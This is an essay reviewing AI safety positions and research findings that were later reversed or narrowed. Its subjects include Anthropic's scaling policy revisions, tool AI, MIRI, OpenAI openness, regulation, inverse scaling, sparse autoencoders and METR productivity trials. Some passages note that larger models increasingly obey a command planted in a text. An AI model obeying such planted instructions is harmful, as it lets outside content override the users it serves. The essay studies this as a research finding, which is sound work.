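Most strategic positions end when their holders stop defending them. This is weaker evidence of a mistake than a failed forecast, because people also abandon sound positions that have become unpopular or hard to maintain. For five positions in AI safety, there is enough of a written record to show what the holders claimed, what others based on it, and whether the holders now think the claim was wrong or circumstances changed.

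### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 matched levels of AI capability with safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic has since said it hoped the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards early and that other companies would copy it. It also hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act, and that governments would be ready to help by the time the required safeguards became too hard for one company.

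Some of this happened. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union also built on these frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

The thresholds, however, did not clearly show when the risk had become high. Anthropic activated the third level because it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but nine months later it still had no strong case that the risk was high. Laboratory studies were so slow that by the time they were finished, more powerful models were available.

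Anthropic had called its Responsible Scaling Policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but the policy always included an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years.

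| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version, with the pause commitment |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception; less frequent full testing; less detailed rules for tests and safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research; no more promise to define each level's tests one level ahead |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Third-level security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
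| 3.0 | February 2026 | No pause commitment; regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | A trust that helps oversee the company may request outside review of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised threshold for automated research; full Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

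Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy as the newest on 2 December 2026. That version still contains two promises to delay models that could automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic will delay such a model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own safety measures are weaker than theirs. Both promises depend on Anthropic's position relative to competitors, whereas the original policy required a pause whatever competitors did, unless the emergency exception applied.

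### Karnofsky's reasons and his critics' replies

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and he regrets this. He writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and he doubts that unilateral commitments to pause were ever a good idea.

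Karnofsky mainly argues that a commitment works when it is ambitious but achievable. Blocking attempts to get weapons advice out of a model was hard, but teams across Anthropic could do it, and he thinks they would not have done it as well without the policy. The policy's higher levels seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff therefore had a reason to argue that a model had not reached the threshold, which made risk assessments less honest. He also expected a lone pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

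Karnofsky attributes the change mainly to design flaws and denies that it was a response to recent political disappointment. Anthropic gives more weight to circumstances, including a political climate hostile to regulation. Its 2026 policy also cites the collective action problem that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. METR's original 2023 proposal had already discussed this problem and recommended an exception to deal with it, so on this point design flaws are the more convincing explanation.

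People who had relied on the promise objected. One critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and argued that a commitment the company can rewrite whenever it likes is not a commitment. Another reader had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the "if this, then we stop" structure, and said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected drastic revisions and had seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who relied on it.

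Critics also quoted his earlier writing in favour of conditional pauses. He replied that those passages were about building a consensus for regulation, and that he had discussed exceptions at the time. An early defender of the policies agreed that they depended on becoming law, and thought they deserved less weight now because circumstances had changed and such laws had become very unlikely. Another objection was that the law had not been so unhelpful, since the EU's code of practice already tells developers to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

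The critic who remembered the employees' assurances also objected more broadly that in 2023 much of the field had chosen to develop tests and conditional commitments first, instead of asking governments directly to slow AI down. The critic estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had moved into such plans, though another researcher thought this estimate was too high. One participant who had disagreed with the critic about the policies in 2023 wrote that the critic's view had aged better and promised to explain their own mistake at more length, but still rejected significant parts of the critic's argument.

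Williams and Freund were less troubled than many, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They preferred an honest retreat to a promise the company would not keep, but worried that other companies would also retreat without adopting the new reporting.

Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic slowed down voluntarily. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a delay to the release. Anthropic may extend the delay in January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision, and the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

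The delay is evidence against the view that a company under competitive pressure will never slow itself down. It is less informative about binding promises, because Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, and six weeks is far shorter than the years that Karnofsky feared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that the industry needs to slow down enough to stay safe. He also argues that a safety-minded company at the frontier can lead others to raise their standards. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the same company also makes its rivals race faster, and that its safety standards are too low to justify this.

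Karnofsky's preference for achievable goals has some early support. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system for finding weaknesses in its weapons filters almost three months before the target date. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, so outsiders have learned more about its effort than about the remaining risk.

### Karnofsky's case for "tool" AI

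Karnofsky had changed his mind in public before. In 2012, while running the charity evaluator GiveWell, he published a long critique called *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. The institute, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, argued that a superintelligent AI would be catastrophic unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. Karnofsky objected that this argument assumed the AI would be an agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions to achieve a goal.

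Karnofsky's alternative was an AI that works as a tool, like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it for the driver to follow or ignore. A much more capable AI might work the same way, presenting plans and reasons for people to accept or reject. Its developers would not need a perfect description of human values, and could use it to study the dangers of agents before building any. He said he would drop his objection if someone answered it, and he listed things that could change his mind. Even so, he concluded that GiveWell should not recommend the institute to donors.

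Yudkowsky replied within weeks. He argued that a driver can judge a route at a glance, but nobody can check a plan with thousands of steps in a field that no human understands. He added that a program that searches possible plans for the one with the best result has already done much of an agent's dangerous work before it displays anything.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky gave a different reason for abandoning his position, which was that he had misjudged AI experts more than the technology. He had guessed that they had strong reasons for being unconcerned but had not bothered to explain them, and the difference between tools and agents seemed likely to be one of these reasons. After getting to know researchers in the field and seeing how they received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he no longer believed they had such reasons. By then he was leading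 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, which made AI risk a priority that year and gave the institute $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research.

The distinction between tools and agents held for a while, as the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 mostly answered questions and left users to act. Developers then let them browse the web, run code and work on long tasks, because a tool that waits for approval at every step is slower and less useful. Tools therefore offered partial protection for a few years, and removing it took no technical breakthrough.

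Other parts of the 2012 critique have held up better. Karnofsky doubted that the institute could develop a theory of safe goals reliable enough to risk the world's future on, and the institute later gave up hope of finishing one in time.

### A careful team builds it first

The Singularity Institute began in 2000 and at first aimed to create advanced AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky soon concluded that an AI with badly chosen goals would be lethal. The new plan was to solve that problem in theory and have a small, careful group build a "friendly" AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. Donors supported this work for two decades. In 2018 the institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began keeping most of its new research secret to avoid helping less careful developers.

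People still disagree about what the plan was. Some critics say a handful of unelected programmers intended to take control of the world's future. Defenders reply that Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, was meant to prevent that by having the AI act on what humanity as a whole would want if it knew more and had thought longer. They add that MIRI mainly did mathematics and did not insist on building the AI itself. MIRI's strategy in 2017 was for some careful project to build a limited AI and use it to end the period in which others could cause a catastrophe.

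The earliest documents support the critics on who was supposed to build the AI, and the later ones support the defenders. Both sets depend on the same two claims, that a small group could solve the safety problem in time and that the group could then stay ahead of everyone else.

At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the research programme it had started in 2017 had made too little progress. Meanwhile, large companies were making rapid gains with deep learning, which produces systems whose inner workings nobody designs step by step. In January 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would take priority over research. He thought research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and saw that the public and politicians had become more willing to listen in 2023. Later in 2024, MIRI said its aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier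 AI development worldwide.

On this account, MIRI erred in being too hopeful about its research, but its circumstances also changed when ChatGPT's release gave it an audience it had not expected. Its leaders could fairly say that they had not reversed their main belief, because they had warned all along that unsafe superintelligence would kill everyone and had changed only their proposed remedy. Nobody knows whether a careful team could have succeeded with more money or different methods.

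MIRI also did not become less confident after giving up its plan. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The strategy they now favour requires governments to cooperate, and the field has repeatedly changed its expectations about such cooperation.

### OpenAI and openness

OpenAI's founders announced the organization in December 2015 as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Elon Musk and Sam Altman argued in interviews at the time that AI would be safer if many people had it, because no single person or company could use it to dominate the rest, and the many well-meaning users would restrain the few malicious ones. Supporters had pledged $1 billion. Openness also helped OpenAI recruit researchers who could have earned more elsewhere.

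OpenAI first clearly departed from openness in February 2019. It worried that people would use GPT-2, a system that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version at first. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. By then other researchers had built similar models, and OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The danger may have been exaggerated, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to reveal the harm that openness would eventually cause.

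When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training data, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to favour openness. He said that sharing extremely powerful AI made no sense and that everybody would find this obvious within a few years.

OpenAI has also denied that there was a reversal. In 2024, during a dispute with Musk, it published an email that Sutskever had sent him in January 2016, weeks after the launch. Sutskever wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and that "open" meant that everyone would benefit from the results, not that OpenAI would share the science. Musk agreed. The email is good evidence that the founders privately expected to change course. But donors, recruits and other researchers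 saw only the public argument, which contained no such limit.

Sutskever's prediction has not come true so far. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model for anyone to download, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. In August, OpenAI released two models with open weights, so anyone could download and modify the numbers the models had learned in training. It did not release the training data, and its most capable models remained closed. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained a copy of the larger model to be dangerous in biology and hacking, and judged that this copy stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

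OpenAI's leaders have described both openness and secrecy as mistakes, partly because "openness" covers different things, from publishing a paper to releasing the weights of a model that could help to make a weapon. The broad claim that openness is safer was too simple, but events have not yet shown which models a developer can safely release. Competition also favoured secrecy in 2023 and openness in 2025, so it is hard to tell how much the safety arguments influenced either decision.

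### Whether governments would act

Before 2023, many people in AI safety assumed that governments would not restrain AI and that asking them to was naive. In December 2022, the researcher Katja Grace challenged this in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. She found that people around her dismissed the idea after very little thought, although societies had often slowed or forgone other technologies.

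The mood changed within months. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in May the heads of the leading AI companies joined scientists in warning that AI could cause human extinction. President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and Britain hosted an international summit. Anthropic, among others, now assumed in its strategy that political will would grow as the technology became more capable. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, but the governor of California vetoed a state bill, SB 1047, that would have required large developers to take precautions against catastrophes.

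In 2025 many people gave up on the American government. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, and at the Paris summit in February Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". A year later Anthropic described safety regulation as a long-term project that would not happen by itself as AI advanced. Karnofsky thought this should lower confidence in campaigns for an immediate pause even more than in conditional policies, because he had seen almost no interest in a pause. The critic who had preferred direct regulation replied that political support was about what he had expected in 2023, or slightly better. The two drew different conclusions from the same three years because they had started with different expectations.

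People who had given up on all AI regulation were already too pessimistic in 2025. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, a ban that Amodei had publicly opposed. California and New York then passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks. None of these measures would stop a company from training a dangerous model, but they were more than those people had expected.

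The federal government then also changed direction. On 29 September 2026 the White House published an accord on "super intelligence", its preferred name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. These cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

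The original accord had no dates, but the White House announced several after a meeting on 3 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same day, which is a weaker commitment (Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

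The accord contradicts the view that this administration would do nothing about AI safety, but it falls well short of what people hoped for in 2023. It does not include a pause, and the companies can leave it, as Anthropic dropped its own commitment. Its dates make it easier to check than most strategic claims, because by February 2027 anyone will be able to ask which companies hired an auditor and which boards met.

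Amodei now wants Congress to go further. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI may be used to build better AI. Nolan reports that the limits could include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model helps develop the next one, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. Mowshowitz, usually a critic, agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum standard and leave states free to do more.

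Each of these judgments about political will was fair for its year, but it was a mistake to assume, when making long-term plans, that the mood of 2022, 2023 or 2025 would last.

### Coding the five positions

The outcomes below describe what happened to the claims, not what their holders did. For instance, MIRI has abandoned its old plan, but nobody has tested whether a careful team could have carried it out. For political will, the table uses the hopeful claim of 2023 and 2024 because more of the field's plans depended on it than on the pessimism before and after. Somebody gave up each of these five positions, so the share of them that failed is not a base rate.

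| Original claim | Outcome | Route | How the holders explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to pause will hold AI companies back until safeguards are ready | Shrunk: better safeguards, but no binding pause | Mostly error | Karnofsky cites design flaws; Anthropic also cites politics |
| "Tool" AI greatly weakens the case for worrying about superintelligence | Reversed | Error | Karnofsky misjudged why experts were unconcerned |
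| A small, careful team should build friendly AI first | Unresolved | Both | MIRI cites slow research and a more receptive public |
| Openness makes AI safer | Unresolved | Disputed | Sutskever called it an error; OpenAI later said it had never planned to stay fully open |
| Political will to restrain AI will grow as AI becomes more capable | Shrunk: some laws and a voluntary accord | Both | Anthropic cites a shift towards competitiveness, and says that will does not grow by itself |

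## Technical findings and research bets that were reversed or shrank

When a strategic claim rests on an experiment, another team can often repeat the test on a newer model or against a better comparison. This makes it easier to tell why the claim failed than it is for claims about promises or politics. The original result may have been wrong or true only of the models tested, or people may have drawn a wider conclusion than the experiment could support.

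### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and by 2022 they had improved steadily as developers trained larger ones. Some safety researchers suspected that this training also produced faults that grew with size. A larger model might be better at copying human mistakes, or more likely to repeat a familiar phrase when the user had asked for something else. If they were right, developers could not count on a larger model to fix the faults of a smaller one.

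*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants submitted 99 tasks, and the organisers awarded 11 small prizes but none of the larger ones, because no entry met the criteria for those. The organisers also tested the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case entrants had only found a quirk of the public ones. In one winning task, the model had to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", but larger models increasingly preferred "fonder". In another task, the model had to give the first digit of π after π was redefined as 462. People agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

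In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the same 11 tasks. The largest PaLM model took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest.

| Trend with PaLM | Number of tasks | What the tasks required |
|---|---|---|
| Worse with size, then better (U-shaped) | 6 | Repeating a sentence with a mistake in it; changing a famous quotation; applying a rule of logic; answering negated questions; rounding numbers; judging bets |
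| Better with size | 1 | Doing arithmetic after misleading examples |
| Still worse with size | 4 | Using redefined symbols; breaking a pattern; choosing the more informative fact; ignoring a command planted in a text |

Seven of the 11 trends therefore changed direction. Wei and colleagues speculate that each task contains an easier one that medium-sized models do instead. For example, a small model asked what a beagle is *not* a type of would answer at random. A medium-sized model would link beagles to dogs but ignore the "not", so it would do worse than chance. A large enough model would also account for the "not" and answer correctly.

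The recovery was often slight. On several of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM model still scored about the same as the smallest or lower. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added a single worked example, none of the four remaining tasks still showed a steady decline.

McKenzie and colleagues also received results for GPT-4 on five of the tasks. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at the rule of logic and did well at choosing the more informative fact, a task PaLM had got worse at as it grew. But it was worse than every GPT-3 model at changing famous quotations.

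The contest's measurements were mostly sound, but the trends held only for the models tested. Some reversal was likely anyway, because the organisers chose 11 of the 99 tasks for showing a decline, though the check on private models should have removed most of the flukes. The task on a rule of logic was also flawed, because the right answer to every question was "Yes", so a small model that always answered "Yes" would get a perfect score without using the rule. The claim that some abilities get worse as models grow has shrunk, since fewer tasks support it and a better prompt often helps.

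Larger models do not always recover. In the task with the planted command, performance improved with training compute up to about 10^21 operations, then got worse. McKenzie and colleagues think that the smallest models could not do the task at all, while the largest followed instructions well enough to obey the planted one. Anyone who had tested only small models would have expected this security problem to disappear as models grew.

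### Sparse autoencoders and the hope of full understanding

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal calculations produce its outputs. Its most ambitious supporters hoped to reverse-engineer whole models, so that safety researchers could look for deception inside a model instead of relying on how it behaves in tests.

One obstacle is that a single number inside a model usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these concepts. It converts the model's activations (its internal numbers at a given moment) into a much longer list of features, then reconstructs the activations from that list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises using many features at once, so only a few are active at any time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as a language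 or a request for medical advice.

Researchers invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling them to larger models and studying their basic science. But few teams compared the method with simpler ones on a useful task. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, most studies relied on stand-in measures, such as how accurately the features reconstructed the activations.

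In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team published such a comparison. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. The sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the raw activations, even though a detector built from a few meaningful features might be expected to cope better with unfamiliar cases.

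*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found much the same across a wider range of datasets. Averaged over the datasets, probes that used sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary ones in every condition tested. Sparse autoencoders had also seemed promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods gave similar results. The two studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent. But the DeepMind team had staked much of its own research on the method, so it had little reason to want a negative result.

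A more basic problem is that nobody knows the true features of a real model, so nobody can check whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial data with known features. The sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

One commenter objected that detecting harmful requests was a poor test, because there had never been much reason to expect interpretability to help with it, and that the experiment mainly tested whether detectors generalise better when they rely on a few concepts. The objection is fair, since a linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, while interpretability may be most useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to label. But supporters of the method still have to show that it finds such problems.

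Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, had already lowered his aims by July 2025, when he no longer hoped for complete reverse-engineering but told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he thought partial understanding could help in combination with other safety methods. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made the change of strategy explicit, saying that the team would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choose those it was well placed to solve, and measure progress on practical tasks. The team also urged other researchers to do the same.

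*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* still defends the goal of understanding networks completely, citing progress in finding simpler circuits (parts of a network that carry out a particular calculation) that accurately describe what the network does. It also argues that such understanding makes it much easier to tell what is really going on in a model. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so before they had their theories.

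That argument is a reason for some researchers to continue, but not for a safety plan to depend on their success. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly distinguishes between thinking it is reasonable to work on sparse autoencoders, because future ones may prove valuable, and believing that the current ones are great.

Many researchers read too much into early results on sparse autoencoders, inferring that because people could interpret the features, the features would be useful. Cardiologists had made the same kind of inference when they assumed that fewer extra heartbeats meant fewer deaths. It is still unclear whether researchers can fully understand a model, because one team's decision to stop pursuing that goal does not show that it is impossible.

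### Did anyone predict that machines would not grasp human values?

An old worry in AI safety was that a machine would follow its instructions literally and miss their point. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. GPT-4, released six years later, usually did what its users meant.

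Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI's leading researchers should think aligning AI is somewhat easier than they had before. He said MIRI had described two difficulties. The first was to obtain a function that people can consult and that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. The second was to make an AI care about what that function recommends. On the first, Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett thought GPT-4 had come close to solving this first difficulty, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. He did not accuse the researchers of predicting that AI would fail to understand people.

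Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said he had been talking about what an AI prefers, and that nobody knows how to reliably build any preference into an AI, let alone something as complicated as human values. He said better predictions help with this about as much as smoother ball bearings help to build a perpetual motion machine. He conceded that MIRI had not expected GPT-4 and had not worded its explanations with such a system in mind. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was attacking a claim he had not made.

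Another reader summarized the two views in a way Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. According to this summary, MIRI thinks human values are such a small target that an AI will not come to care about them by chance, while Barnett thinks a very short instruction, to ask GPT what is good, now points to roughly the right target.

Critics of this idea pointed out that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is just as short and solves nothing. Its defenders replied that a language model built into the AI would have the same information as the AI and keep up with its decisions, unlike a person on the telephone. A more technical objection was that an AI with better knowledge of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including harmful ones. GPT-4's good answers do not show whether good goals have become easier to specify relative to bad ones, which is the comparison that matters.

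Some narrower expectations did fail. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early, and said this changed some of their models of AI. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised another person's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". AI systems have understood English sentences for years without gaining that kind of control, so the remark looks wrong. The error matters for strategy because safety researchers can use AI that understands language. Barnett suspected that MIRI had expected this ability to arrive too late for that, just before machines became dangerous.

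The claim that it is hard to make an AI care about human values is unresolved, and the people in the discussion could not agree on what would count as evidence. Some thought that developers' success in steering a model's behaviour showed some control over its motives, while others saw only a system that predicts text well. GPT-4 counts against MIRI's stories if they are read as forecasts that capable AI would take ordinary requests absurdly literally, but not if they are read as warnings about preferences.

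This case resembles Tetlock's study, in which the experts could all explain Gorbachev's reforms afterwards. MIRI's researchers had not recorded in advance how a system like GPT-4 would bear on their argument, so each side could reasonably interpret the old texts as supporting its own view.

### Developers who worked more slowly with AI

If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous systems may arrive sooner than past trends suggest. Much of that research is software development, and early experiments on artificial coding tasks had found large benefits from AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested for these benefits on real work in a trial for METR.

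Sixteen experienced developers, who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. Before starting, they had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply in other settings, and that future models might speed up developers even in the same setting.

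People soon used METR's trial to argue against claims of large AI speedups. When Anthropic researchers estimated that the company's Opus 4.5 model had made their research two to three times as fast, one online commenter did not believe it. The commenter cited METR's evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them, and said they would be surprised if the true gain were above 50%. This was more reasonable than treating the 19% slowdown as permanent, but it still assumed that people would overestimate the help from newer tools by about as much as they had with older ones.

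METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The table shows how long a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take with it.

| Trial | Developers | Minutes with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 119 | 102–139 |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 82 | 62–109 |
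| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 96 | 85–109 |

Both later ranges include 100 minutes, so the figures alone do not prove that AI saved time. METR also considers them unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

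The missing developers and tasks were probably those for which AI helped most, so the true time savings were probably larger than the table shows. METR thought AI was likely helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) went further, describing a "material acceleration" from recent models. That conclusion depends on interviews and the likely direction of the bias as well as the measurements.

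People also read too much into the second trial. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts saying that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost.

Since then, METR has tried other ways to measure the effect, each with its own weakness. In a METR (2026) survey on AI use, the median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. They may have been doing different work from the developers in the trial, or they may have overestimated the benefit as those developers did. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

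Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, and he assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids asking anyone to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The comparison measures the improvement from one model to the next, but not the total benefit of using AI.

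METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which the AI Futures Project relied on in November, is also uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test results are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

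The original trial was probably right about its developers and their tools, although with only 16 people the slowdown could have been as small as 2%. People who took the result as evidence about AI in general, rather than about the models tested, overread it. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed may hold for longer because it is partly about people, but the size of the error may have changed.

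### How quickly a correct finding can expire

The first METR trial collected its last data in June 2025. By February 2026, METR believed that developers were getting more help from AI than the trial had measured. The tools and the way people used them had changed, and nobody had found a serious mistake in the original work.

A finding about AI can replicate and still be out of date. If somebody repeated METR's trial today with Claude 3.5, they might get the same 19% slowdown, but the result would be of little use to anyone planning for current models. This is much less of a problem in medicine, where the result of the hormone therapy trial is still useful decades later.

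Publication delays make findings more likely to be out of date by the time strategists use them. Suppose a finding about AI models has a 50% chance of becoming false each year as new models appear. If a study takes six months to publish and a strategist reads it six months later, there is already a 50% chance that its finding no longer holds. If the strategist then bases a two-year plan on it, the chance that it holds until the plan ends is about 13%. The real rate is unknown and surely differs between kinds of findings, but even a much lower one would matter for long plans.

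Newer measurements may be hard to get, so people may keep citing old results that nobody has managed to replace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR's second trial had a related problem because developers had become too attached to AI to work without it.

Anyone who relies on an experimental finding about AI should know which models it came from and what must stay the same for it to remain true. A finding that depends on a model being too weak to do something is likely to stop being true soon. One that depends on how people judge their own work, or on what a company has an incentive to hide, may last longer. Guessing which way an outdated finding has changed is risky. Developers went from losing time with AI to probably saving it, but models that had been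 getting better at ignoring planted commands started to obey them.

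## Can a reversal rate for AI safety be computed?

Lists of reversals don't include the total number of claims made, even when people report their own mistakes. In *Exercise*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organiser asked readers to share a claim they had made and no longer endorsed. One reader had believed until about 2020 that specialised AI services would be cheaper and more powerful than a general AI. Another had expected AI to jump from below human level straight to superintelligence. The organiser did not ask which of their claims they still believed, so the replies can't be used to calculate a reversal rate.

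### A board with ten seats

Philosophers of science have argued about how to count failed theories since Larry Laudan published *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* in 1981. To show that a theory can succeed without being true, Laudan listed theories that had worked well but described things that do not exist, such as caloric, a fluid that supposedly carried heat. He reckoned that for every successful theory whose objects scientists still believe in, one could find "half a dozen" whose objects they no longer believe in. That would be a failure rate of about 86%. The pessimistic induction goes further and concludes that most of today's theories are probably false too.

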